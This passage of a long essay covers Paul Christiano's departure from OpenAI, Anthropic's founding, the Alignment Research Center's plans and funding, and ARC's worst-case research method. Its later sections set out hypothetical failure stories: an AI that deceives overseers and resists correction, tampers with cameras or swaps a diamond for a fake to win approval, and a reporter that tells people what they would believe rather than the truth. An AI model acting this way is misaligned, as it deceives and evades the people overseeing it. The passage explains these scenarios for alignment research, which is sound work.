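Hao's reading helps explain Amodei's claim that disagreements over safety were not enough to make him leave. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has to care a lot about whether the people controlling it are honest, so for Amodei, whether he could trust Altman was probably itself a question about safety. It is harder to say how much of the distrust came from safety and how much from fights over credit. Some of his reported grievances had little to do with catastrophic risk. According to Hagey and Jin, Amodei felt Altman underplayed his role, and he was angry to be left out of the loop about a meeting with Barack Obama.

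Near the end of 2020, Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he couldn't work with Brockman. In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo that contrasted two kinds of AI company. A "market" company such as OpenAI tries to improve the world by building and selling products, while a "public-good" company does safety research and deals with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

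### The two exits compared

Christiano left within weeks of the Anthropic group and had worked closely with some of them. But he left to do something quite different:

| | Christiano | Anthropic's founders |
|---|---|---|
| Who left | One person | A group of seven, with others following |
| Research | Theory, mostly on paper | Experiments on large models |
| Organisation | A nonprofit | A public benefit corporation |
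| Money needed | Little beyond salaries | $124 million in the first round and $580 million in the second |
| Competing AI developer | No | Yes |
| Public comments on OpenAI at the time | Recommended its applied alignment work | Thanked Altman and wished OpenAI well |
| Comments on its leaders since | No criticism in his 2023 interview with TIME | Amodei accuses them of dishonesty |

Most of these differences follow from the kind of research Christiano and Anthropic's founders wanted to do. Christiano's theoretical work could be done on paper and didn't require training a large model, so he could start ARC by himself, without a product to sell or a data centre.

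Anthropic's founders wanted to study problems that they thought would appear only as models grew. In the 2022 podcast, Dario Amodei said that a model's overall skill at predicting text improves smoothly as it gets larger, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. In his example, a model with five billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) always failed to add three-digit numbers, while one with a hundred billion got the answer right 70 or 80% of the time. He thought that dangerous behaviour might arrive just as abruptly, and that researchers could use existing models to practise for it.

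Daniela Amodei gave an example closer to safety. If you repeatedly ask a small model a question it can't answer, it may produce incoherent text. Some larger models seemed to have learned to give false answers that were harder to catch, because the falsehood showed only when someone rephrased the question. She said she didn't think the models intended to lie. But if problems like this depend on model size, researchers who study only small models will miss them.

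This kind of research was already expensive, and the founders expected it to become much more so. Dario told the Council on Foreign Relations that they first measured the benefits of scaling on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and forecast that the trend would continue for models costing up to $10 billion. A few donors could perhaps have paid for the early models, but the founders would eventually need far more than donors were likely to give. In the Bloomberg interview, he said Anthropic "needs to be a company, it needs to have a business model" because the models are so expensive to create.

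The founders made Anthropic a public benefit corporation. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) explains that such a company must by law balance its shareholders' interests with a broader mission, in this case developing AI responsibly. It can raise money from investors in a way that a nonprofit can't. But investors still expect a return, and Anthropic could hardly provide one without selling its models. Hagey and Jin reported that by 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were worth more than $300 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public.

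### Did Anthropic have to become a competitor?

I think it's mostly true that the founders had no choice once they decided to study large models, but this needs two qualifications.

Some of the research didn't need large models. When Anthropic announced its $580 million second round, it reported progress in explaining mathematically how small language models produce their behaviour, but it had only begun to understand one kind of behaviour in large ones. A group that cared only about this work could have made considerable progress on a modest budget. But the founders had defined their programme more broadly. Daniela Amodei called capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful, the "central pillar" of Anthropic's research, with safety research built around it.

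The founders could also have studied large models at a company that already had them, such as OpenAI, where Dario Amodei had been vice-president of research. But they distrusted OpenAI's leaders too much to stay. Access from outside wouldn't have been enough, because OpenAI's customers could send text to GPT-3 and read its replies but couldn't look inside it. To do the research they wanted, the founders had to work for a company that owned such a model or build one themselves.

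Anthropic's founders created a rival to OpenAI because they had quarrelled with Altman and their research needed computing power. They could have used OpenAI's computers if they had trusted him, and even after the quarrel they could have left without competing with OpenAI if they had been theorists. Christiano's choice of research explains why he could leave without founding a rival, but it isn't evidence of how well he got on with Altman.

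Founding another AI developer risked pushing every company to move faster, and Amodei seems to have taken this seriously. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic had delayed the first version of its AI model, Claude, by roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the model was or whether it wanted to "kick off a race". He also argued that a developer can lead by example. Anthropic published a policy that requires stricter precautions as its models become more dangerous, and he said that other companies followed within a few months.

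Critics can reply that whatever Anthropic did with its first model, it went on to build and sell increasingly powerful ones. Whether it has done more good by its example than harm by competing depends on what OpenAI and Google would have done without it, which nobody can observe. Christiano avoided this tradeoff by doing theory, though he gave up the influence that comes with having a leading model.

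### What the friendly words are worth

Polite public statements can hide a serious dispute, as Amodei's may have. In December 2020 he thanked Altman and said they had the same goal, but if Hagey and Jin are right, he had been shouting at Altman earlier that year.

This weakens one argument that Christiano had no dispute with OpenAI. He spoke well of his old team in 2021, but people often speak well of a company they have just left. The evidence that he had no dispute is still stronger than it was for Amodei. Christiano recommended that people apply for applied alignment jobs at OpenAI, which goes further than wishing the company well. Two years later he gave the same main reason for leaving, while Amodei's emphasis moved from research to trust.

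Hagey and Jin's account of the quarrels doesn't mention Christiano. This is only weak evidence that he stayed out of them, because the account is mainly about a handful of executives and he managed a small research team.

### What they had in common, and why he didn't join

Christiano and the founders had done some of the same research. Dario Amodei co-authored the papers on iterated amplification and debate, and he said in the 2022 podcast that some of the founders had worked on the original research on learning from human preferences. When Anthropic launched, it listed that research among its team's achievements and said it would look for better ways to build human feedback into AI systems, which was close to what Christiano's team had been doing at OpenAI.

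Christiano and Anthropic's founders were also in a similar position, in that OpenAI was doing some of what they wanted alongside a lot of other things. The founders wanted an organisation that put all its effort into their bet on scaling and safety, while Christiano wanted to spend his time on theory.

Hao writes that many people who worried about catastrophic AI came to feel that OpenAI had taken their safety work, including RLHF, and used it for ends they opposed. Christiano could have felt the same way, since he had done more than almost anyone to develop RLHF. But when he looked back in 2021, he was proud of having got people at OpenAI excited about the method.

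In his interview with TIME, Christiano didn't say why he hadn't gone to Anthropic with his colleagues, and the interviewer didn't ask. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic was a poor place for the work he wanted to do. Dario Amodei said its founders had an "empirical science mindset" rather than a more philosophical or theoretical one. Amodei thought that work on future dangers could become unproductive if researchers didn't ground it in the problems of current models. Christiano was leaving OpenAI to look for alignment methods through theory, and joining Anthropic would have meant moving from one company built around experiments to another.

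He may also have wanted to stay independent of any AI company, given what he told TIME about the value of people who aren't "lab partisans". In the same interview, he said he had "reasonable relationships" with people at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this had made it easier for ARC to test both companies' models. An Anthropic employee would have found it much harder to test OpenAI's. He doesn't seem to have stayed away out of hostility to Anthropic, because he later took on a role in its governance.

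## ARC's start in April 2021 and how it meant to influence AI labs

Christiano announced ARC, a nonprofit for research on intent alignment, on 26 April 2021. He was its only researcher at the time. He was "pretty optimistic" and saw a good chance that his theoretical work would yield big improvements in alignment within the next few years, and a good chance that leading labs would adopt them.

ARC needed both of these to happen, and Christiano didn't give a probability for either. If he meant 60% for each, for example, and the two were independent, the chance of both was 36%.

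Christiano's immediate goal was to build a small team working on theory. He had no hiring process yet, but people could fill out a form to hear when he was ready to hire. He expected ARC to expand later, "maybe starting quite soon", into implementing and studying methods from its theoretical work, helping labs adopt alignment methods, and doing some work on forecasting and strategy.

### From an algorithm to a lab's practice

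A few days later, in his question session, someone asked how exactly ARC's work would lead to a better future. For ARC's first projects, Christiano described a chain of steps:

1. ARC finds ideas for algorithms, or ideally one whole algorithm. They have to work well in practice, labs have to be able to use them today, and they have to leave everyone much better placed for future alignment problems.
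2. ARC shows that the ideas are worth using.
3. Labs adopt them. ARC helps by publishing the ideas, talking to people at labs and consulting for labs that want help with implementation. It also advises people who are pressing labs to take alignment seriously on what they should ask for.

If ARC managed to find the ideas, he was "reasonably optimistic" about the rest.

He also hoped that ARC would eventually give labs well-justified advice on which algorithms to use or on deployment decisions. Some labs would follow it because they cared about alignment, and others might do so because they wanted to look socially responsible to their employees, funders, competitors or the wider public.

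### Could a small outside group do this?

Christiano gave about even odds that someone could find an algorithm that looked right on paper. Someone also asked him how many more ideas researchers needed before they could reliably build human-level AI without a catastrophe. The question counted ideas comparable to using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour, to teach an AI human values. His median was around 10 to 20, with a significant probability on zero and another on very high numbers. A handful of people would struggle to have 10 or 20 such ideas in a few years, but ARC could make a useful improvement without solving the whole problem.

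The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also needed methods that labs could practically use, because a lab that makes its model noticeably worse for the sake of alignment will lose customers to one that doesn't. In reply to a question about its first hiring notice, ARC wrote that it wanted "competitive" methods, meaning ones that don't make the resulting AI much weaker.

Showing a lab that a method is worth using was probably harder than Christiano made it sound. The lab would have to do the work of adopting the method right away, but much of the benefit would come later, with AI systems more powerful than any that existed in 2021. RLHF didn't have this problem, because people immediately preferred the retrained models' outputs.

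ARC was also badly placed to provide the evidence, because a lab would presumably want to see a method work on a large model and ARC didn't have one. Its researchers worked with pen and paper, and could nearly always rule out an algorithm by thinking of a plausible situation in which it would fail. But they acknowledged in the same reply that it's "not obvious whether a given algorithm works in practice". Somebody inside a lab would probably have to find out, so Christiano's plan for ARC depended partly on applied teams like the one he had just left.

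RLHF, the obvious precedent for an alignment method that labs adopted, isn't a very good precedent for ARC because researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it using their own companies' models and computers. Its success is evidence that labs will adopt an alignment method that improves their products, but much weaker evidence that they will adopt one from outsiders, particularly if the benefit is years away.

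Unlike most small nonprofits, ARC had a founder who knew the people he needed to persuade, including Jan Leike at OpenAI and the former colleagues who were starting Anthropic. This made it much more likely that someone at a lab would read ARC's work and take Christiano's calls. But Leike's later complaints about OpenAI suggest that even sympathetic contacts might be unable to get their employers to spend money on his ideas.

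Consulting and talking to labs also take up researchers' time, which Christiano seems to have expected. Asked about the right ratio of researchers to support staff, he said he eventually wanted to hire people who took part in research but mainly explained it, set priorities and dealt with the outside world. He imagined 25–50% as much of that work as of frontier research.

Advising people who put pressure on labs would take less effort from ARC, and having a specific method to ask for would make those people's demands much stronger. Any lab can say it takes alignment seriously, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise, but they can more easily check whether it uses a particular algorithm. However, a lab that adopts a method for its image has an incentive to put as little as possible into it, and Christiano had worried about giving "social cover" to irresponsible projects.

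Elsewhere in the session, he explained why a new scheme for funding charitable projects hadn't caught on, saying that change is "usually driven by organic changes rather than clever ideas". He was talking about the funding scheme, but ARC's own plan was to find a clever idea and get large companies to change because of it.

Christiano thought there was probably plenty of time. His median date for AI that makes the world economy double every four years was 2065, with perhaps a 25% chance by 2040, though he asked people not to hold him to these numbers. But in September 2026 he wrote that there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI "in the very near term". Working out the theory first and persuading labs afterwards makes more sense with forty years left than with two or three.

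By then he had also found more direct ways to influence labs. He joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and, according to his MATS biography, was a technical advisor at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. He was no longer relying on ARC's original plan alone, but he was still its executive director, so these roles don't show that he had given up on the plan.

### The fallback

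Christiano also thought that if ARC found a good method but couldn't demonstrate its value or get labs to adopt it, the alignment community would still be much better off with a proposal that everyone felt good about and advocated. Together they would have a better chance of getting it adopted, and any lab that took alignment seriously could use the proposal to work out its next steps.

This is a reasonable fallback for a failure of persuasion, because many researchers asking for the same thing are harder to ignore than one small nonprofit. It doesn't help if ARC never finds a method. It also requires alignment researchers to agree with each other, which they rarely do. In the same session, Christiano listed what he saw as their main disagreements:

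- how likely an AI is to learn to look good to the people training it, in a way that turns dangerous in new situations, instead of learning to do what they want
- whether people will be able to understand what AI systems know, with some effort, or whether it will quickly be beyond them
- how much time there will be to adapt as AI improves, and how far future problems will resemble the ones people can foresee

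Researchers who disagree about these questions will usually disagree about which methods are good enough, so a proposal could persuade nearly everyone only if it would work no matter who was right. ARC was looking for roughly this kind of method, which made the fallback more realistic for ARC than for most groups. But requiring the method to work in every case also made it harder to find. ARC wrote that most researchers at MIRI, where Eliezer Yudkowsky works, didn't think its goal was achievable without some kind of philosophical breakthrough.

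### Legal form and early money

ARC is a 501(c)(3) organisation, the main category of tax-exempt charity in the United States, so it needed donors.

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on the risks of advanced AI, recommended $265,000 in general support as its first grant to ARC. According to a later grant record from Open Philanthropy, this was in March 2022, almost a year after ARC was announced. The grant would have paid for one or two researchers for a year at the salaries ARC was advertising. Open Philanthropy described ARC's aim much as Christiano had, as developing alignment strategies that industry could adopt today and that would scale to future systems.

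In 2022, ARC received a much larger sum, $1.25 million, from the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. After FTX collapsed that November, ARC announced in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that it would return all of the money, which it believed "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. ARC set the money aside until it was clear how to return it responsibly.

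ARC called returning the grant a particularly straightforward decision, because it hadn't spent most of the money and had other supporters who were happy to fill the gap. It thought the moral question was harder for organisations that had already spent their grants and were less likely to raise more. In a 2024 update, ARC wrote that it had returned the grant to the FTX bankruptcy estate, minus legal and administrative expenses.

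Open Philanthropy may have helped fill the gap. In November 2022 it recommended a second grant to ARC, again for exactly $1.25 million, this time over two years. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, gives the same month and amount in *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* (2022). Neither funder mentions FTX, so the match could be a coincidence.

ARC wasn't short of money for long. It took in $4.5 million in 2022 and spent $1.4 million, according to Intellispect, which compiles the tax filings of American nonprofits. Cause IQ, a similar service, reports revenue of $10.0 million for 2023. Christiano took no pay from ARC that year, while the researcher Jacob Hilton earned about $299,000 and Mark Xu about $225,000, according to Lucido Data's *Alignment Research Center*.

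### How fast ARC grew

In the question session, someone asked whether ARC would stay at around three researchers and a few understudies or grow to thirty people, like MIRI. Christiano said he would like to hire a few people in 2021, with a median of perhaps two researchers. If things went pretty well, he expected ARC to double every one to two years for a while. He would be surprised if he wanted ARC to stop growing before it reached ten people.

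Christiano expected the first hires to be people who wanted to do his kind of theory. But he said he might do enough theory on his own to change his mind about how promising it was, and hire for something else.

By December 2021 Christiano had made one research hire. *ARC is hiring!* listed two research staff, Christiano and Mark Xu, and said that ARC wanted one or two more in early 2022. It offered $150,000 to $400,000 a year and preferred people who could work from its Berkeley office. ARC was eight months old, so missing its target by one person doesn't mean much.

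ARC's later numbers are harder to compare with the plan because it soon began doing work besides theory. The middle column below shows how large ARC would have been if Christiano had made two hires in 2021 and ARC had then doubled every two years, the slower of the rates he mentioned.

| Date | People, on the slower plan | Actual staff |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 3 | 2 researchers |
| End of 2022 | 4 | 8 employees of all kinds |
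| June 2023 | 5 | 3 permanent theorists and up to 3 temporary ones |
| September 2026 | 15 | 5 researchers and 1 person in operations |

ARC as a whole was well ahead of plan at the end of 2022, based on Intellispect's figure of eight people, but many of them probably worked on evaluations (tests of what AI models can do) or in operations. In *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, from June 2023, ARC counted only Christiano, Xu and Hilton as permanent members of its theory team. Its current staff page lists Christiano, Hilton and three newer researchers, but not Xu. Going from two researchers to five in a little under five years means doubling about every three and a half years.

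ARC's revenue in 2022 was three times its spending, so it could have afforded to grow faster. Few people could do the work and each one needed a lot of attention, which probably limited its growth. By 2023 the theory team was running into open problems in mathematics and computer science. Applicants took a three-hour test of puzzles in both subjects and then spent a day at the office. Team members often met their research advisor twice a week, so a team with three permanent members could take on only a few newcomers at a time. In January 2024 ARC paused hiring, expecting to resume later that year.

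The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is hiring again, mainly for visits of about ten weeks, which is how most of its team joined. It is also inviting interest from engineers who would use AI to automate its research, though it doesn't know whether or when it will hire any.

ARC's evaluation work has since grown much larger than its theory work. The evaluation team became a separate nonprofit, METR, which spent $8.2 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. Grantable, which also compiles tax filings, reports that ARC itself paid out a single grant of $4.5 million that year. The money may well have gone to METR as its share of what the two had raised together. In 2021 Christiano had mentioned advice on deployment decisions only as later work, to follow the algorithms. Testing models turned out to be a quicker way for an outside group to help labs, because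 it didn't require a breakthrough in theory first.

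## The founding premise: methods that work however neural networks turn out

In March 2021, about a month before he announced ARC, Christiano published the premise behind it in a blog post called *My research methodology*. He began with the kind of AI he most wanted to avoid, one that strategically deceives him and resists his attempts to correct it. He called such an AI "egregiously misaligned". OpenAI's sentence-copying summarisation models didn't fit this description, because they weren't hiding anything or resisting correction.

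His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Most ways of avoiding egregious misalignment depend on facts that nobody knows yet, such as what neural networks learn, how they behave in new situations, and how this changes as they get larger.
2. It should be possible to avoid egregious misalignment whatever those facts turn out to be.
3. Researchers should therefore look for a training method that survives every plausible case. Nobody should be able to tell a plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned AI.

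Under this worst-case approach, one plausible story of how a method could fail is enough to reject it, so researchers can reject most proposals without training a model. Christiano thought it was often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to work out how it would behave in practice. Researchers can also spend much of their time on simple or extreme toy cases, because the method has to work in those too. A method that passed would have a good chance of working on future AI, even if nobody could predict what that AI would look like or when it would arrive.

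He accepted that this was a much higher bar than usual and that the task might be impossible.

### Why expect such a method to exist?

The second step of the argument is the weakest because it rests on an intuition, and two commenters challenged it almost immediately. They objected to the original post's description of egregious misalignment as "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode". One thought it was perfectly natural, since an AI with almost any goal has reasons to gain power and avoid correction. The other worried that newcomers would think an AI could become dangerous only if someone added unusual code to it, when training a giant model to please human raters might be enough. Christiano still felt fine about what he had written, but he reworded it because two people had found it confusing.

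Another commenter defended the original wording by comparing AI to bridges. Most possible bridge designs would fall down, but it would still be very strange for a real bridge to collapse as soon as its builders finished it. Someone replied that this depends on somebody being able to sketch a bridge that stays up, and that nobody could yet do that for AI.

Christiano said his more basic intuition was that if he wrote some code and it was now searching for ingenious ways to kill him, something had gone extremely wrong in a preventable way. He compared this to opening a compressed file that secretly makes a computer record everything its owner types. Software may well be this insecure by default, but he thought programmers should be able to avoid this by writing the code right.

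Christiano said that if someone asked him whether it should be possible to design a bridge that stands up even in the worst case, his gut reaction would be "why would that be possible?" He didn't see AI this way, and said that if he came to, it would in some sense change his bottom line.

Christiano thought egregious misalignment was more like a security hole, which results from a design mistake, than a bridge collapse, which will happen to any bridge if the load is heavy enough. He wasn't claiming that engineers should always plan for the worst case. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't prove much, because software without security holes is rare too.

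Another commenter asked why Christiano wasn't much more pessimistic given the history of cryptography, in which attackers have broken systems that supposedly had mathematical proofs of security. Christiano said he wasn't sure, and that he might become more pessimistic if he worked through concrete cases where people's analyses had been wrong in subtle ways. His impression was that theorists could usually describe attacks on a real system easily, and that the holes remained mostly because people don't care very much about security.

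### Proposing a method and breaking it

Christiano wrote that his research basically alternates between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. His first example was learning from human feedback.

In the example, an AI predicts what its cameras would show if it carried out various plans. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI looks for plans whose videos they would rate highly. If the AI understands the world better than the people do, some plan might involve gaining influence in ways they can't see and using it to hack the cameras. The cameras could show a fiction that looks much better than any future the AI could really bring about, so the AI would pick that plan.

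Christiano thought this was pretty likely to happen eventually, but far from certain. For his purposes, the story only had to be consistent with what he knew about the world. He concluded that human feedback couldn't handle the worst plausible situation, so he kept looking for a method that could.

One improvement is to give people AI assistants that point out consequences they missed, as in amplification and debate. Christiano had a failure story for these methods too. An AI trained on a huge amount of video might learn to predict things that happen off-screen, such as what code a computer is running. Finding such a good model of the world might take far more computation than the AI can do when it answers a question. People then couldn't split the work into pieces for the assistants, and they couldn't find out what the AI knew about events off-screen.

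What he does next depends on how the search is going:

- If he can't break an algorithm, he fills in more of its details, which usually makes it easier to break.
- If a precise algorithm still survives, someone should build it and see how it works in practice.
- If all the algorithms fail, he tries to design a new one that handles the failures.
- If he can't think of a new one, he examines the failure stories more closely, in case they contradict something he knows.
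- If the stories hold up, he tries to combine them into one story about why alignment could be impossible.

He considered the last of these a second way for the work to succeed, because it might reveal what makes alignment fundamentally difficult.

### What makes a story plausible

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked Christiano how he knew when a failure story was convincing enough to send him back to search for algorithms. Christiano answered that he considers a story plausible until something shows that it isn't, so his bar is pretty low.

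Christiano told Filan that he usually starts a story by writing some simple code that a neural network might have learned to execute. He then describes a world in which that code performs well, and adds an assumption about training that fits what researchers currently know.

Christiano tests a story mainly by adding detail. In the camera story, for instance, the AI might change configuration files to create a security hole that people can't understand, then send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. If the details contradict each other or known facts, he has to change the story or throw it out.

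One of his own stories failed this test, at least at first. He was trying to break a method called imitative generalization, which looks for a model of the world that people can understand and use to make good predictions. He imagined an AI that predicted everything by simulating atoms and never had to relate those atoms to things like people. But no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself.

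The original difficulty came back with a more realistic AI, which would have to think about some things in less detail but might still use concepts very different from human ones. Christiano concluded that the failure could probably happen.

The test leaves a lot to judgement. One commenter pointed out that the same basic story seems to defeat any method. The researchers overlook some situation, and the AI learns a rule that works in every situation they considered but fails in the one they missed. Christiano said he basically started there, then tried to explain what the AI had learned and why this would lead it to kill people. He could only fill in a limited number of details, since nobody can specify a billion parameters one by one.

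The commenter still didn't feel able to use the method himself. This is a weakness, because two careful researchers could follow the same procedure and reject different algorithms.

### Why the method has to be competitive

Christiano also rejects a method if he can tell a story in which it makes the AI uncompetitive. He compares each proposal with an "unaligned benchmark", a simple way of training a capable AI without solving alignment. The aligned version should take only a little more computation to train.

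Without this requirement, developers could easily avoid the camera problem by not building AI systems that choose plans people can't understand. But if such systems turned out to be very effective, someone would have a strong incentive to build them anyway.

Christiano told Filan that some of his colleagues worried less about this. They thought it would be okay if aligned AI were a little slower or dumber, since people don't want to destroy the world and would hold off on deploying some systems. Christiano was "really scared" of a world in which safety and competitiveness conflicted strongly.

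Researchers can't settle this entirely through theory. Even if they show that a method's extra cost has some limit, they would still have to measure whether it makes training 1% or a hundred times more expensive.

### A diamond in a vault

Near the end of ARC's first year, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) applied the worst-case approach to a single problem in detail. ARC announced the work in *ARC's first technical report* and described it as the clearest way to understand its research and how it planned to solve alignment in the worst case.

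The example involves a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. The building has so many sensors and machines that its owner can't operate it, so an AI does. Part of the AI is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI looks for actions that lead to videos they would like.

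Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The owner could install more cameras, but a sophisticated enough AI might fool those too. Christiano and his co-authors also thought it was unnecessarily dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that was supposed to guard it.

But the predictor seems to "know" about the tampering, because otherwise it couldn't predict what the camera would show afterwards. The researchers therefore add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training the reporter to report what the predictor knows, even when people can't check the answer.

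The obvious approach is to train the reporter on questions that people can answer. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can follow everything that happens, including clumsy attempts at tampering. Suppose they correctly label 1,000 clips from these sessions. They hope the reporter will learn to answer honestly and keep doing so when a much stronger AI operates the vault.

This is plausible because the predictor already has to understand what is going on, and translating that understanding into human language may be the most natural way to answer questions. A reporter that does this is called a "direct translator". But a "human simulator" would fit the labels equally well. It works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

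Christiano and his co-authors describe the difference more precisely by assuming that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by probabilities. A person might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". The predictor might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space. The direct translator finds the diamond among these points and converts its position into the person's terms. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and guesses the rest as a person would.

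Both reporters get all 1,000 training clips right, but they disagree about a new one:

| Clips | What happened | What people would say | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 training clips | The diamond stayed in place | Still there | Still there | Still there |
| 200 training clips | An obvious theft | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| 1 new clip | A theft hidden by camera tampering | Still there | Gone | Still there |

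Training changes a network to reduce its errors, and neither reporter makes any, so the labels don't favor either one. It isn't obvious which one training would find. If it finds the human simulator, the AI once again has an incentive to tamper with the camera whenever this would fool a person.

Adding another 10,000 clips wouldn't help, because people would still label only what they could understand. If they made mistakes, training would favour the human simulator. With five wrong labels among the original 1,000, a perfect human simulator would copy all five and still score 1,000, while a perfectly honest direct translator would score 995. Christiano and his co-authors mostly ignored such mistakes, because the method has a problem even when every label is correct.

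In "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", a counterexample is valid only if the AI understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. One example is an AI that predicts a convincing picture because it plans to swap the diamond for a fake, but answers that the diamond is still there. These conditions avoid arguments about borderline cases, such as what counts as tampering.

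### One repair and how it fails

One possible fix is to collect labels from someone who knows more than an observer. A trusted person operates the vault and tries to fool the people watching. The operator knows what really happened, so they label the clips.

Suppose a person could think of a hundred security flaws in the camera. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and uses 9. An observer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates the observer will give the wrong answer, while the direct translator will usually get it right. Examples like this are much better training data than the original set because they give the direct translator an advantage.

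But a different bad reporter also does well. It reasons as well as it can using everything people could understand, instead of imitating one observer who checks three flaws. It would effectively check all hundred flaws and notice that the operator had used number 9. It would be wrong only when the predictor had also missed the tampering, and then the direct translator would be wrong too. So the labels again don't distinguish the good reporter from the bad one.

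The stronger AI then takes over, and it might exploit some fact about transistors to corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to any human. The bad reporter would miss the corruption because it depends on physics that people don't know, while the direct translator would report it.

Another repair is to have AI assistants teach people the missing science. But training assistants that can explain everything the vault's AI knows might take far more computation than training the vault's AI itself, so this repair might not be competitive even if the assistants were completely honest. Christiano and his co-authors compared a future version of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second might take much more computation to train.

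Some repairs don't rely on better labels. A human simulator takes so little from the predictor that it would work almost as well with a different one, so training could penalise reporters that work with many predictors. In *ELK prize results*, its write-up of a contest for ELK proposals, ARC described a counterexample in which a reporter first tests that the predictor works as expected. The reporter would then presumably give bad answers with any other predictor, and so escape the penalty without becoming honest.

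The difficulty is that an AI's concepts may not match human ones. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC acknowledged that it didn't know how to do direct translation. It worried that a simple search for a mapping from the AI's model of the world to a person's would find the human simulator instead.

### Real networks are messier than this

Christiano and colleagues admitted that no real AI is likely to think by running one large Bayes net. They wrote that any model people train will reason in a "messy and complicated way". It might use simple shortcuts, different methods for different situations, or algorithms they couldn't think of.

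They kept the example because an AI might plausibly reason like this about at least some things, which was enough under their rules. They also expected that messiness would, if anything, make an honest reporter harder to train.

Christiano had similarly argued in *My research methodology* that a larger and messier network is more likely to have some parts that people can easily understand, but less likely to have only such parts. He hadn't seen any alignment method that worked because a model was complicated, and he was sceptical that a method that failed on simple reasoning would succeed on complex reasoning.

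This is a good reply to anyone who hopes that complexity will solve the problem by itself. It is less convincing if real networks share some helpful feature. For instance, training might nearly always find the direct translator, for reasons nobody can work out on paper. The simple approach would then work in practice, and ARC would have rejected it over a failure that never happens. Christiano accepted this possibility to some extent, and thought there was a reasonable chance that experiments would reveal facts that make alignment easier.

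### Can theory do without experiments?

A researcher who never runs experiments also risks fooling himself, because he has no results to correct his mistakes. One commenter doubted that the worst-case approach was faster, because showing that a method survives every plausible story presumably requires understanding how it behaves, which the approach was supposed to avoid. The commenter also worried that solutions to toy cases would work only on toy cases.

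Christiano replied that researchers can move quickly until they find an algorithm that is hard to break, and he thought they were a long way from that. Once they had one, it would be unclear how close it was to something that really worked, but he suspected it would have the right basic shape.

His reply makes sense for the early stages. If every known proposal fails in a simple imaginary case, there isn't much need to run an experiment. The speed advantage shrinks as the algorithms improve, and he seems to have agreed. He expected practical work to "ultimately dwarf" theoretical work by orders of magnitude, even if theory produced a very good algorithm. Somebody would have to write and debug the code, collect the data, and measure how well current models do the tasks that the method depends on. He didn't expect a proof of safety either. At best, he expected convincing arguments and some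 years of failed attempts to find a plausible failure story.

Christiano wanted theory and applied work to go on at the same time. He thought there might be a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only experiments would matter, so he didn't think applied researchers should wait for theory.

### Why he did this outside OpenAI

Any explanation of why this research belonged outside OpenAI is partly inference. The problem doesn't seem to have been new to Christiano, since he had called something very close to ELK the biggest open problem when hiring for his OpenAI team.

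The daily work was very different, though. He told Filan that he had spent years mostly writing code, "and now I just stare at whiteboards". This probably suited him, since he saw theory as his natural strength. He also acknowledged that he chose his research partly because he was a theorist, and that he didn't always think theory was the best option.

The worst-case approach probably fitted poorly with running an applied team. Under that approach, one story about a future AI is enough to reject human feedback, yet the job of Christiano's team included applying that method to GPT-3. Christiano believed both that the method was worth using now and that it would eventually fail, but the two beliefs lead to very different work. An applied team tries to improve this year's model, while Christiano wanted to spend his time on cases that might never come up.

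Theoretical research also made little use of OpenAI's models, computers and customers. A company might reasonably lose patience with a project that could take years and had perhaps an even chance of finding nothing.

He might still have been able to do theory at OpenAI. A company can employ a theorist without asking him to manage an applied team, and his research would have been cheap to support. The mismatch was a good reason to stop leading the team, but a weaker reason to leave the company.

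In the comments on *My research methodology*, Christiano wrote that he was "finally going back" to theory, but definitely not because he had come to believe the algorithms weren't ready for applied work. This also supports his account, since it means he hadn't lost faith in what his old team was doing.

### The 50-50 estimate

In the post, Christiano guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy that looks as if it works. In the April question session, *AMA Paul Christiano alignment researcher*, he had given slightly higher odds, 50-50, that such a method was possible at all. He didn't explain the difference, but the lower figure may allow for the possibility that a method exists and nobody finds it. Both estimates are for a method that looks workable on paper, so the chance that it would also work in practice must be lower.

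By the end of the year he was still at about 50-50, and he told Filan that his more doubtful colleagues fell into two camps:

- Researchers at MIRI thought an AI's intelligence might be so bound up with its goals that nobody could extract the knowledge and leave the goals behind.
- Many researchers at AI labs thought that existing methods would probably do, or that it was more useful to run experiments and adapt to what they found. They tended to expect AI systems to reason in ways that people could follow.

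People in both camps thought he was likely to spend years "going around in circles" and eventually give up.

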